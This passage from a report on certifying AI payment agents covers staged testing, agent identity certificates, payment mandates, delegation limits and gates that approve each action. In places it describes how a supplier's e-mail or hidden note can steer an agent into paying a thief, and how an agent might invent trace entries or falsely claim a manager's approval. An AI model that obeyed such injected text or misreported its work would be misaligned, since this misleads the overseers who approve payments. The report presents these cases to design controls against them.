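Trading firms already set such caps. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which has a UK version in the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) handbook, requires a firm to set limits before it deploys a trading algorithm. The limits cover the number of instruments and venues, the size of positions, and the price, value and number of orders.

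There are no agreed pass marks for the stages of an agent's entry into a live workflow. The following conditions would be reasonable for an agent that pays invoices.

| Stage | What the agent does | What should count as passing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Works on copies of the accounts | Every applicable rule has a test; the agent makes no forbidden payment in repeated runs; other errors stay below a stated rate |
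| Shadow running | Proposes payments on real invoices, which nobody sends | The number of clean cases supports the firm's target error rate; the agent catches all the planted rare cases; staff can explain every disagreement |
| Capped live running | Sends small payments under a daily limit | The agent makes no forbidden payment; its records match the bank's; staff have tried the off switch; every permitted kind of action has occurred |
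| Full running | Works up to the limits in the certificate | The agent passes regular retests, and a forbidden payment sends it back to an earlier stage |

A firm could shorten this testing for an agent that only drafts payments. For an agent that releases large payments, even 3,000 clean cases may be too few, in which case the firm would also need a person or a separate check on each payment.

### What existing certificates witness

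A company that buys an agent today is more likely to see one of two other certificates or a bank's own validation report, each of which covers different things.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which organisations control their use of AI. PYMNTS's *ISO 42001 May Become a Payments AI Governance Benchmark* (2026) reports that its use is spreading to payments and banking, with the payments-technology company FSS and India's Axis Bank as recent examples. Payment firms need to know where they use AI and who is responsible for it, and the standard can help with that. But an auditor can confirm that a company has a sound procedure for testing agents without running any of them, so a certified company might still have an invoice agent that pays the wrong account.

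AIUC-1 is closer to an agent certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 with more than 50 controls for risks such as planted instructions and unauthorised actions. Certification combines adversarial tests with an audit of the company's controls. BSI, a British standards and certification body, offers the audit (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*) and is separately accredited to certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the requirements include outside tests for harmful and out-of-scope outputs at least every three months.

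Finance companies have begun to adopt AIUC-1. BlackLine, which sells accounting software, announced in November that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certification (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). A month earlier, the American accountants' body AICPA joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents. The partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from such systems (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

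How much an AIUC-1 certificate proves depends on its scope. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser notes that the framework does not define an AI agent. The vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to certify, and which tools, data flows and deployment the certificate covers. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which model versions and tools were audited, and to request the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. AIUC writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Its tests may still be useful, but these overlapping roles give buyers good reason to look at the results as well as the certificate.

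Suppose a company buys a certified invoice agent, connects it to its own supplier file, and gives it permission to submit payments. If the audit covered an agent that could only read invoices, the new arrangement is largely untested. This is easy to overlook because the product's name and certificate have not changed.

Banks validate their models internally. People who did not build a model examine its design and data, compare its results with actual outcomes, and recommend limits on its use. They also monitor it and repeat the work as conditions change. This produces evidence about a particular model and use, so it is closer than ISO/IEC 42001 to what a bank needs before it admits an agent. It suits a credit-scoring model well, since the bank can compare predicted defaults with actual ones across thousands of loans. An invoice agent has no single prediction to check, so its validators would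 have to examine whole traces, often without access to the training data because someone else supplies the model.

| Document | What it covers | Main evidence | What it leaves open for an invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The organisation's management of AI | Audit of policies and responsibilities | Whether this agent behaves correctly |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An agent whose scope the vendor chooses | Technical tests and an audit of controls | How it behaves with the buyer's own tools, data and approval rules |
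| Bank validation report | A model for a stated use | Independent review and comparison with outcomes | How it behaves over long sequences of actions, unless the validators test them |
| Trust Certificate (proposed) | One version of an agent in its envelope | Scenario results | Situations that the scenarios omit |

The validation report and the Trust Certificate come closest to the right kind of evidence for a live payment. A firm could combine the two into its own certificate, using tests based on its own rules and a validator who did not develop the agent. The commercial certificates are useful earlier, when the firm decides which products are worth testing this way.

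### How trading firms test their algorithms

The EU regulation on trading algorithms provides a working example of this procedure. A person chosen by senior management authorises each deployment or substantial update. The firm tests the algorithm in an environment separate from live trading to check that it behaves as intended and keeps working in stressed markets.

Before connecting to a trading venue, the firm also runs a conformance test to verify that the algorithm interacts with the venue's order-matching system as intended and processes the venue's data properly. An algorithm that places bad orders can still pass, because the test does not assess trading decisions. The firm repeats the test before a material update to the algorithm and whenever the venue materially changes its own systems.

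An agent that pays invoices needs a similar test with the bank. If the bank replies that a payment is pending, the agent must not treat this as a failure and send the money again. A test built from regulations might miss this mistake, because it comes from the connection between the two systems.

Once the algorithm is live, the firm must validate it every year. The risk-management function writes the validation report, internal audit reviews it if the firm has an internal audit function, and senior management approves it. The firm must correct any deficiencies. It must also show that its systems can withstand twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

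These rules can apply even if a human confirms every order. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's securities markets authority, ESMA, treats trading as algorithmic when a computer sets a parameter such as the price, timing or quantity, even if a trader then approves the order. It excludes programs that only inform a trader of an opportunity, provided that the execution is not algorithmic either. Human approval would therefore not always exempt an agent at level L0 from testing.

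In its non-binding briefing, ESMA notes that neither the main EU trading law nor the testing regulation specifically addresses AI, and recommends that firms cover their use of AI in the annual validation. The procedure should transfer fairly well to agents, but the tests need more work because a trading algorithm mostly receives prices and quantities, while an agent may receive any text a supplier writes.

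### Knight Capital's eighth server

A thorough test is of little use if a different version goes live. The American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million this way on 1 August 2012, using ordinary trading software, not AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had written new code for a retail trading programme that would open on the New York Stock Exchange that day. The code was meant for eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market, but a technician copied it to only seven. The eighth still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the part of the code that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, without retesting Power Peg afterwards. The new code reused the flag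 (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on.

Seven servers handled orders with that flag correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. From 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It was left with roughly $3.5 billion of unwanted long positions and $3.15 billion of short ones.

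Knight's attempt to fix the problem made it worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, so incoming orders activated Power Peg there too. The old software had been harmless as long as nobody used the flag, but now customers' orders carried it. A rollback is therefore also a deployment, and the restored version needs a certificate valid for current conditions.

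Knight had also installed the new code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. This gave little protection because the retail programme had not opened, so the orders that would expose the fault had yet to arrive. An agent should therefore not leave capped live running until it has performed every permitted kind of action, since a week without problems might only mean that nothing difficult happened.

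Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. The SEC found that a written procedure for a simple double-check of the installation could have identified the missed server. A program can check an agent's installation automatically. It computes a hash of the software on every server, a short code that changes whenever the software changes, and compares it with the hash in the certificate. Any server that doesn't match should lose access to the payment system.

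In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed an annual statement that the firm had "processes" to comply with the SEC's market access rule. The rule required the executive to certify that the controls themselves complied, and the SEC held that the statement was not equivalent to that certification. The same caution applies to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers a management system and does not show whether a particular control works.

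### Changes that should void the certificate

A certificate should lapse when a change could alter what the agent does. Tuan and Sanyal apply this strictly, invalidating the certificate after any change to the code, model version or ontology. ESMA is more flexible and calls for retesting after a "material change", meaning one that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Its examples include new decision rules, new markets, altered risk limits, a replaced data provider and a retrained model.

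The strict rule is easy for a program to enforce, but it would be expensive for a firm that edits its agent's instructions every day. ESMA's approach saves work, but someone has to judge which changes are material, and this is difficult when the changes are to an agent. One added sentence in a prompt, such as "avoid delaying suppliers", might make an agent less willing to question a suspicious invoice.

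A firm could combine them. Any mismatch with the certified version would immediately return the agent to shadow running, and a validator would then decide whether it needs a short retest or a full one. The rules for the invoice agent might look like this.

| What changes | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|
| The underlying model, even if its name stays the same | Void; repeat all tests and shadow running |
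| Instructions or prompts | Void; a short retest may be enough for a small edit |
| Tools, permissions or data sources | Void; add tests for the new actions or data |
| The order in which several agents pass work to one another | Void for the whole arrangement; test it from end to end |
| Scope, such as a new country or a higher payment limit | Still valid for the old scope; test the addition |
| The policy or a regulation | Void for the affected actions; write new tests |
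| Limits, alerts or the off switch | Void until the firm has tested the new control |
| Ordinary data, such as a new invoice | Still valid |

ESMA warns that a series of minor adjustments may together change an algorithm's output materially without anyone having tested the result. The validator should therefore compare each new version with the last one that passed a full test, because each edit may look trivial when compared only with the previous day's version. An expiry date is a further safeguard, and one year, the cycle used in the trading rules, is a sensible maximum for an agent that moves money.

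An agent can change without a new deployment. A model provider may update the system without changing its name or anything in the firm's own files. The firm can ask the provider for a fixed version or, failing that, run a standard set of tests every day and investigate any shift in the results. An agent that keeps notes from earlier tasks can also change as it works. The certifier should either test it with a realistic set of accumulated notes or require the firm to clear them regularly.

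Combining agents that have each passed their tests creates a new system. Tuan and Sanyal leave this problem for future work. One of their ideas is to allow the group only what every member's envelope permits. This would be safe in some respects but could make the group useless, because firms usually combine agents with different permissions. Until there is a better method, the firm has to test the group as a whole.

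Tuan and Sanyal also make certificates non-transferable, so one agent cannot rely on another's. Yet two copies with the same code and model would have identical hashes, even if one worked for the company and the other for a thief. A bank that receives a payment request from such an agent needs separate proof of which copy sent it and who that copy acts for.

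## Proving who the agent is and whose authority it carries

A bank that receives a payment request from an invoice agent must establish which agent sent it, for whom that agent acts, and what the agent may do. One answer does not settle the others. Even if the bank knows that a company's own agent sent the request, for example, that agent may have permission to read balances but not to pay. *AI Agent Identity Certificate (AIC) Extension for X.509 v3* (Wei, 2026), a draft format for agent certificates, treats these as separate layers of identity, authorisation and capability.

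An authority credential provides digitally signed answers to some or all of these questions. The credentials available in late 2026 differ mostly in who signs them and how much the signer fixes in advance.

### How a public-key certificate works

Most of these credentials use the same method a website uses to prove its identity to a browser. The agent's software generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key it keeps secret and a public key it can give to anyone. To sign a message, the software computes a hash of the message and combines it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, but producing a valid signature without the private key is practically impossible. If someone changes 48,200 euros to 84,200 after the agent has signed, the check fails.

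The signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the message. The bank uses a certificate to identify that holder. An issuer, or certificate authority, verifies the applicant's identity and then signs a file that contains the applicant's name and public key, along with an expiry date. The bank already has the public key of an authority it trusts, so it can check the authority's signature on the file.

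Certificates are not secret, so presenting one does not prove who the agent is. The bank therefore sends the agent a random number to sign with its private key. This distinguishes the company's agent from a copy with identical code, as long as only the company's agent has the key. Anyone who steals the key can impersonate the agent. Firms can reduce this risk by keeping the key in a hardware device that signs messages without releasing the key.

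The expiry date limits how long a stolen key remains useful. If the company discovers the theft before then, it can ask the certificate authority to revoke the certificate. The authority then adds it to a public list of revoked certificates or reports it as revoked when a bank checks online. A bank that doesn't check will continue to accept the certificate until it expires.

### A proposed certificate for AI agents

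X.509, the standard format for such certificates, has no agreed fields for AI agents. *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) proposes nine. The last four in the table are optional. The values in the right-hand column are invented.

| Field | What it records | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The version of this set of fields | 1 |
| Trust level | The most authority the agent may use, from 0 to 4 | 3 |
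| Capabilities | Named actions the agent may take | read_data, pay |
| Owner organisation | The company accountable for the agent | The buyer of the goods |
| Platform | The system that manages the agent | The accounts software |
| Delegation depth | How many levels of sub-agents may follow | 0 |
| Kill switch | A web address for stopping the agent | The platform's emergency address |
| Agent class | The agent's field of work | 2 (financial) |
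| Signing-key hash | A link to a separate key for signing messages | None |

At trust level 0, an agent should only observe. At level 1 it may also search and summarise, at level 2 it may change records, and at level 3 it may make payments. Level 4 covers irreversible actions and large payments, and a human must approve each one. A single-task agent's certificate should last 1 to 24 hours, and no certificate should last more than 365 days.

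A bank that receives the certificate checks the issuer's signature, the expiry date, the revocation status and the version of the fields. It then checks that the trust level and capabilities cover the requested action. If the agent received its authority from another agent, the bank also checks that each step of the delegation followed the rules. It must refuse the request if any check fails.

These checks answer the first two questions better than the third. The capability "pay" has no amount or payee, and the profile doesn't define how large a payment must be to count as large. The authority must verify that the request came from a platform acting for the named owner, but Sharif does not require it to check that the capabilities are appropriate, so "pay" on a certificate shows only that the company's platform requested that capability. The profile marks the new fields as non-critical to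 preserve compatibility, so software that doesn't recognise them will accept the certificate and ignore the limits they contain.

Revoking a certificate may be too slow to stop an agent. Sharif wants banks to check a certificate's status at every interaction and authorities to update that status within 60 seconds. By comparison, Knight Capital's faulty software made nearly 90,000 trades a minute. The kill switch is meant to be faster because it signals the platform to halt the agent directly. If the kill switch is unreachable, the platform must treat the agent as revoked.

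Sharif's profile is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops many internet standards. The IETF has not adopted it, and the July 2026 version expires in January 2027. The draft still needs work. For instance, it gives its main extension two different identifying numbers, so software that follows one passage would not recognise certificates that follow the other.

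Wei's profile, from August 2026, is also an individual draft. It differs mainly in requiring the principal, the person or organisation for whom the agent acts, to sign too. The principal's signature covers the agent's identity, its capabilities, the reason for the delegation and a lifetime of at most 24 hours. Someone who took over the company's agent platform therefore couldn't obtain extra powers for an agent without the principal's key.

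Wei offers two modes for comparing an agent's capabilities with its principal's permissions. In the default mode, the authority compares them once, when it issues the certificate. If a manager authorises an agent at nine in the morning and loses the right to make payments at noon, the agent could continue paying until nine the next morning unless someone revokes its certificate. In the other mode, a gateway repeats the comparison at every operation, so the agent would lose its power to pay at noon. The second mode seems better for payments, although it requires the agent to present the principal's certificate as well as its own.

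### A spending limit signed by a person

*AESP* (Wang, March 2026) is a proposal for agents that pay in digital currencies. A person signs the agent's certificate directly. The certificate contains the public keys of both agent and owner, the agent's capabilities, the blockchains it may use, an expiry date and, for each currency, the most it may spend in one transaction without asking.

This specifies what the agent may do more precisely than a bare "pay" does. However, a recipient must already know which key belongs to the person. A bank could register its customer's key when it opens the account, but a shop dealing with a stranger would still need someone to vouch for the key.

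The certificate also contains a hash of the agent's policy. A module outside the agent's control holds the signing keys and accepts a policy only if its hash matches the one in the certificate. It then runs eight checks on each payment: the amount, the time, the recipient, the blockchain, the type of action, whether this is the agent's first payment under the policy, the remaining balance and the budget. A payment that fails any check goes to the owner's phone for a decision. Raising a budget requires a fingerprint or face scan, while adding a recipient requires only ordinary confirmation.

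A recipient list would have stopped the 48,200-euro payment from going through automatically, because the supplier's new account would not be on it. The owner could still approve the account after reading the thief's e-mail, and Wang places such deception outside the protocol's scope. Wang also acknowledges that frequent requests, such as 50 in half an hour, could wear the owner down.

Other gaps depend on how the owner sets the limits. If an agent has several policies, a payment needs to satisfy only one of them, so an old emergency policy with a high limit could allow a payment that a strict everyday policy would block. Limits also apply to each currency separately, so an agent with a limit of 10,000 in each of three dollar-based currencies can spend 30,000 in total.

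AESP has an open-source implementation with 208 tests. Wang hypothesises that it will automatically block at least 90% of unauthorised transactions and stop or escalate at most 5% of legitimate ones. Passing the software tests does not establish either figure, but Wang sets out how to test both.

### Payment mandates

A payment mandate authorises a particular purchase or a limited range of purchases. The best-documented scheme is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. Its current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds of mandate. The merchant receives a Checkout Mandate, which sets out what the agent may buy. The card network and the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, receive a Payment Mandate, which authorises the payment. Older guides, including one from PayPal, describe "cart" and "intent" mandates, which version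 0.2 replaced.

A user who is present sees the final basket and approves "closed" mandates for exactly that purchase. A user who wants the agent to buy something later approves "open" mandates, which set limits. The specification's example shows how an open mandate works:

1. The user allows the agent to spend up to $200 on a particular pair of shoes from one merchant. The open mandates last for an hour and contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
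2. The merchant prices the basket at $199 and signs it.
3. The agent signs closed mandates with its own key. The Payment Mandate names the merchant, the $199 and the card, and both mandates contain a hash of the merchant's signed basket.
4. The credential provider checks the signatures, the payee and the limit, then issues a token for the payment.
5. The merchant checks that the basket is the one it signed and matches the items the user allowed. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to that basket.

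Further conditions in AP2's *Payment Mandate* can restrict the date or payment method, or allow repeated payments within a total budget. Whoever checks that budget must keep a running total of earlier payments, just as checking a 20% portfolio cap requires a record of earlier orders.

AP2 requires a "trusted surface", a screen that uses ordinary code, not a language model, to show the user the terms and obtain consent. In one arrangement, the company that supplies the agent then signs with its own key instead of the user signing. The merchant has only the supplier's assurance that the user agreed, which is weaker evidence than a signature from a key the user controls.

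AP2 forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate for another purchase unless it has received a rejection of the first. This rule looks weak because it relies on the agent to comply, and AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. A credential provider would be wise to keep its own list of mandates that agents have already used.

The AP2 specification defines a payment's upper limit as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives the limit as 100.50, which one program might read as about a dollar and another as about a hundred dollars. For now, AP2 suits shopping better than supplier invoices, because its first version concentrated on cards and left real-time bank transfers for later.

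AP2 is not yet an adopted standard. Google has contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. In April, the alliance announced that it would develop specifications for payments by agents, starting from AP2 and a Mastercard framework (FIDO Alliance, 2026). It says members from Visa and Mastercard chair the group doing this work.

### Visa and Mastercard's agent schemes

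Card networks already replace card numbers with tokens in many online payments. A token is a substitute number that the network can match to the real card and restrict to particular uses, so a thief who copies it from a merchant can do much less with it than with the card number.

Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in 2025, extends this to agents. Mastercard issues a token that a registered agent can use with the cardholder's permission. The network can then recognise that an agent is paying and refuse the token if someone else tries to use it. A separate Mastercard framework, Verifiable Intent, records what the user authorised. Mastercard developed it with Google to be compatible with AP2, and it is the other starting point for the FIDO Alliance's payment specifications.

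Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, also from 2025, deals mainly with identity. The agent signs its web request to the merchant, and the merchant checks the signature against a public key that Visa makes available. The signature covers the merchant's site and a short validity period, so a thief who records the request can't use it elsewhere or much later. The signature shows that an agent Visa recognises sent the request, but not that the purchase is what the customer wanted.

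| Credential | Who signs or issues it | What the signer or issuer fixes | What the merchant or bank can verify | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif's certificate | Certificate authority | The agent's key, owner, trust level and capabilities | Who owns the agent and which kinds of action it may take | Individual draft |
| Wei's certificate | Certificate authority and principal | The agent, its capabilities and a lifetime of up to 24 hours | That the principal agreed to the delegation | Individual draft |
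| AESP certificate | The owner | Capabilities, maximum amount, policy hash and expiry | The owner's signature and the limits, if it knows the owner's key | Open-source software |
| AP2 mandates | The user or agent supplier; the agent signs the final purchase if the user is absent | Limits first, then the exact basket, payee and amount | That the purchase is within the limits | Version 0.2, in development at FIDO |
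| Visa's signed request | The agent, with a key that Visa vouches for | The merchant's site and a short time window | That a recognised agent sent the request | Launched in 2025 |
| Mastercard's agent token | Mastercard | The card, the agent and the cardholder's permission | That the right agent is using the token | Launched in 2025; Verifiable Intent in development at FIDO |

Agents already make some purchases on these networks. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, reports that Visa announced live agent transactions in July. Common rules are still at an early stage. The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026) describes a September initiative to help card networks and digital wallets recognise one another's trusted agents while keeping their own risk controls. EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for card payments,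 has released a draft framework for comment. It would let the parties to a card payment see what the customer has authorised the agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

A merchant may have to support several schemes for some time. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. Andrew Shikiar, chief executive of the FIDO Alliance, wrote in September in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the industry still lacked a reliable way to confirm who or what is behind an agent's transaction.

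### Narrowing authority when an agent delegates

An invoice agent might hand part of its work to other agents, such as one for domestic suppliers and one for foreign ones. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, points out that such a chain can also include outside models, data providers and wallet operators. Knowing that the company authorised the first agent is then not enough, because every step with economic consequences must stay within the company's mandate.

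The usual safeguard is that authority may shrink but never grow as agents pass it on. Let *T*, *C* and *d* be an agent's trust level, its set of capabilities and its remaining delegation depth. Sharif requires a child agent to satisfy three conditions:

*T*<sub>child</sub> ≤ *T*<sub>parent</sub>, *C*<sub>child</sub> ⊆ *C*<sub>parent</sub> and *d*<sub>child</sub> < *d*<sub>parent</sub>

The third condition guarantees that the chain ends. The second has a loophole, because in this profile only the trust level restricts an agent whose list of capabilities is empty, yet an empty list counts as a subset of every list. A parent that may only read data and pay could therefore create a child with an empty list, and a program that simply compared the two lists would accept it. Sharif adds that a child must not have capabilities its parent lacks, which should rule this out, but a bank would be safer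 refusing empty lists.

Even a correct subset rule doesn't limit combined spending. If an agent with a daily limit of 100,000 euros gives two sub-agents the same limit, neither has more authority than its parent, but together they can spend 200,000 a day. Wang prevents this by reserving each sub-agent's budget from what remains of the parent's. If 60,000 euros were reserved for a sub-agent paying domestic suppliers, at most 40,000 would be left for one paying foreign suppliers. Every payment by a sub-agent also reduces the parent's budget, and the owner must sign each sub-agent's certificate.

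The schemes differ on how long a delegation chain may be. AESP allows five levels by default. Wei advises against more than one sub-agent below the first agent, because responsibility becomes harder to trace with each level. AP2's current specification does not cover delegation between agents.

### Splitting a broad request

A single agent can also have too much authority. A firm may give its agent standing permission to read, export and delete records because different tasks need different powers. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, propose a temporary certificate that limits the agent to the powers needed for the current request.

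In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, a user asks an agent to find duplicate records, show them and delete the one the user approves. A single certificate for the whole request would let the agent delete records while it was still searching, so Zhu and Wang split the request. The first certificate allows the agent to read and summarise records. The second covers only the record the user has chosen, and the system issues it only after the user confirms the deletion.

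The same split works for a request to find the invoices due this week, show them and pay the approved ones. While the agent is reading the invoices, it has no power to pay, so an instruction hidden in a supplier's note can't trigger a payment. The second certificate covers only the invoices the manager has selected.

A server creates each certificate from the user's own message. Attachments, web pages and the agent's earlier answers can't add authority. The server hides tools that the request doesn't need and compares every proposed action with the certificate. If the user asks for an entry of 23.50 and the agent proposes 2,350, the server refuses the action or asks for clarification.

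Zhu and Wang prove that a certificate cannot give the agent more power than its standing permissions allow, because each action must satisfy both. They also show that an executed action stays within the user's request, provided that the certificate's interpretation of the request is correct and the system does not underestimate what a tool will do. A language model may well help with that interpretation, so it can be wrong even if the rest of the system works perfectly.

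The researchers first tested certificates they had written themselves on 176 artificial tasks. In the tasks designed to test for these failures, an agent without certificates always either saw a risky tool it didn't need or had an action accepted that went beyond the request. With certificates, neither happened. No unsafe action took effect in either condition, because the underlying system already held risky actions for review. The certificates also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that ended in completion or a draft for review from 100% to 86%, because the system asked for clarification in the rest.

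Real language models then interpreted the requests and planned the actions in 306 trials. Again no unsafe action took effect, but the system accepted drafts that went beyond the user's request in 9% to 27% of the tasks designed to provoke such drafts. A draft is harmless until someone approves it, but Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved about a quarter of forbidden actions even with the best display. A stricter way of setting the certificates' limits would have eliminated these drafts, but the system would have done substantially less useful work. Zhu and Wang devised this method after seeing the failures and applied it only to recorded trials, so it still needs testing on new ones.

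### How European banks identify outside companies

European banks have dealt with a similar problem for years. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a licensed company may read a customer's bank account or start a payment from it with the customer's consent. Before this system, many such companies logged in with the customer's password, much as agents now do at some American banks.

Technical rules that took effect in September 2019 require these companies to identify themselves to the bank with a qualified certificate from an issuer that public authorities supervise. The certificate gives the company's name, its authorisation number, its regulator and its permitted roles, such as reading accounts or starting payments. One type of certificate protects the connection between the company and the bank, and another seals messages so the bank can later prove what the company sent.

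The certificate identifies only the company. The customer must consent separately, and for most electronic payments the customer's approval must also be tied to an amount and a payee. Even if a company's certificate shows that it may start payments, the company has no authority over a customer's money until that customer agrees.

Even in this system, if a regulator withdraws a company's licence, the company's certificate may remain technically valid until its issuer revokes it. A careful bank therefore also checks the public register of licensed companies. Any certificate for agents would need a similar check against current permissions, especially if it lasted for a year.

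Qualified certificates also identify companies but not their software, so if a payment company runs ten agents behind one certificate, the bank can't tell which agent sent a request. A European bank could combine three credentials: the company's qualified certificate, the agent's own key and the customer's mandate. AP2 already allows for part of this, because a Payment Mandate can name the company that starts the payment and restrict the agent to approved companies.

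### When a valid credential accompanies a bad payment

If the mandate names the supplier but not its account, the bank can confirm every credential behind the 48,200-euro payment and still send the money to a thief's account.

A thief can exploit an agent's signing key without stealing it. An e-mail with new bank details may be enough to trick the agent into signing a payment to the wrong account, and the signature will be genuine. Hardware that protects the key from copying doesn't prevent this, because the agent is allowed to use the key.

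A mandate can also omit part of what the user wanted. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The merchant and the credential provider can check the number of tickets and the price. No standard condition covers a good view, so the agent could buy two poor seats for $990 under a valid mandate. AP2 lets developers define new conditions, and an unsure merchant can bring the user back to confirm, but both safeguards require someone to notice what is missing.

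If something goes wrong, the signed mandates and receipts show what the user approved and what the merchant and payment processor accepted. This evidence is valuable in a dispute, but it may arrive after the money has gone, and AP2 does not determine who bears the loss.

A signature like the merchant's in AP2 could partly prevent invoice fraud. If suppliers signed their invoices, including the bank details, a thief could not change the account without the supplier's private key. The buyer would first need to get the supplier's public key from a reliable source, because otherwise the thief could send a new key with the new account. Until suppliers sign their invoices, the buyer needs evidence about the particular payment, including who confirmed the new account and how.

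## Certifying a particular action before it is carried out

An execution certificate for the supplier's invoice has to cover the account number on this payment, the person who confirmed it, and the money the agent has already paid out that day, because the agent's test results and the company's mandate don't settle these. Two papers from 2026 describe such a certificate in detail. Liu Yanglet and colleagues specify what it should contain and prove what follows if a firm requires it, while Tang and colleagues focus on how a gate should test it.

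### Propose, certify, execute

Liu Yanglet and colleagues divide the work among three roles. The agent turns a task into a proposed trace, and the certifier approves, rejects or escalates it. An executor, such as the program connected to the bank, acts only if the certifier approves the trace.

In symbols:

- Agent: *x* → *τ*
- Certifier: (*τ*, Π, *H*, *D*) → *π*, ⊥ or Escalate
- Executor: *τ* → *o*, only if the certifier has returned *π*

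Here *x* is the task, *τ* the trace, Π the policy, *H* the certifier's memory of past actions and *D* outside data, such as a list of restricted securities. The certifier can return a certificate *π*, a rejection ⊥ or an escalation. The outcome is *o*.

The certifier rejects a trace that breaks a rule. It escalates if the evidence is incomplete or the action exceeds its own authority. Liu Yanglet and colleagues argue that escalation is sometimes the only permissible answer, because the rules support neither approval nor rejection. Their example is a bank that can't establish who owns a possible shell company it is screening. Their argument depends on the premise that a refusal also needs grounds. A firm could instead refuse by default, which would suit payments to unconfirmed accounts but be harsh on loan applicants.

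The certifier can examine the trace so far before each irreversible step and certify that step, instead of issuing one certificate for the whole job. If an agent pays 40 invoices in a morning, the certifier can check each payment in light of the earlier ones.

The certifier can run on the same computer as the agent if it is a logically separate program. A certificate can include a manager's approval, although some actions need no human approval.

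### What the safety theorem assumes

Liu Yanglet and colleagues base their main result on three axioms.

1. **Policy boundary.** The policy Π determines a set *L*<sub>Π</sub> of permissible traces.
2. **Sound certification.** The certifier approves only permissible traces: *L*<sub>cert</sub> ⊆ *L*<sub>Π</sub>.
3. **Execution authorisation.** The executor acts only on traces that the certifier has approved: Execute(*τ*) ⇒ *τ* ∈ *L*<sub>cert</sub>.

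The theorem is that every trace submitted for execution is permissible:

Execute(*τ*) ⇒ *τ* ∈ *L*<sub>Π</sub>

To prove it, suppose the executor acts on *τ*. By the third axiom, *τ* is in *L*<sub>cert</sub>. By the second, everything in *L*<sub>cert</sub> is in *L*<sub>Π</sub>, so *τ* is permissible. This result covers the trace the agent proposed, and a further axiom about conformance extends it to what actually happens.

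The proof is correct, but the second axiom assumes most of the conclusion. If a certifier wrongly approves one forbidden payment in a thousand, that payment goes out with a certificate attached.

A sound certifier can still approve harmful behaviour if the policy is badly specified, as Liu Yanglet and colleagues acknowledge. If the company's rules let an agent accept new bank details from an e-mail, a thief can send their own account details, and the certifier will approve the payment because it follows the rules.

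The traces in the theorem are also records, so they can be false. A made-up entry about a phone call to the supplier could make a forbidden payment look permissible. The certifier should therefore take important facts from systems the agent can't write to, such as the bank's list of payments or the software managers use to give approvals.

The paper reports no experiment, so it does not show how sound a real certifier can be. A firm can get close to soundness for a simple rule such as a daily limit, because a short program can apply the rule and a tester can try amounts on both sides of the limit. Getting close is much harder for a rule about whether a document is genuine.

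### The ten parts of a financial certificate

For finance, Liu Yanglet and colleagues propose a machine-readable certificate with ten parts. The right-hand column applies them to the supplier's invoice.

| Part | What it witnesses | For the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Which agent acted, and in which version | The invoice agent, in the version that passed its tests |
| Principal | The person, desk, client, fund or institution it acts for | The company that owes the money |
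| Purpose | The business reason and permitted scope | Settling this invoice |
| Source | Access to the evidence and where it came from | The invoice, the order and the confirmation of the bank details |
| Policy | The laws, mandates and internal rules that apply, with versions | The payment policy in force today |
| Risk | Checks on limits, restricted lists, exposure or liquidity | The size of the payment and the day's total |
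| Approval | Human approval or escalation, where required | The manager's approval of this amount and account |
| Computation | Formulas, code, units and values that others can recompute | The match between the invoice and the goods received |
| Privacy | Checks on access to data, storage and disclosure | Who received the supplier's bank details |
| Conformance | Whether the completed action matched the approved one | The bank's confirmation of the amount and account |

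The conformance part can't be used to authorise the payment, because it records what happens afterwards. The gate therefore has to use the other nine parts, and the system adds the conformance part once the bank has replied.

Each part should point to something the certifier can check. An agent might falsely state that the manager approved the payment, which Liu Yanglet and colleagues call a fake certificate. A signed entry in the approval system is much better evidence, because the certifier can look it up and compare its amount and account with those of the payment.

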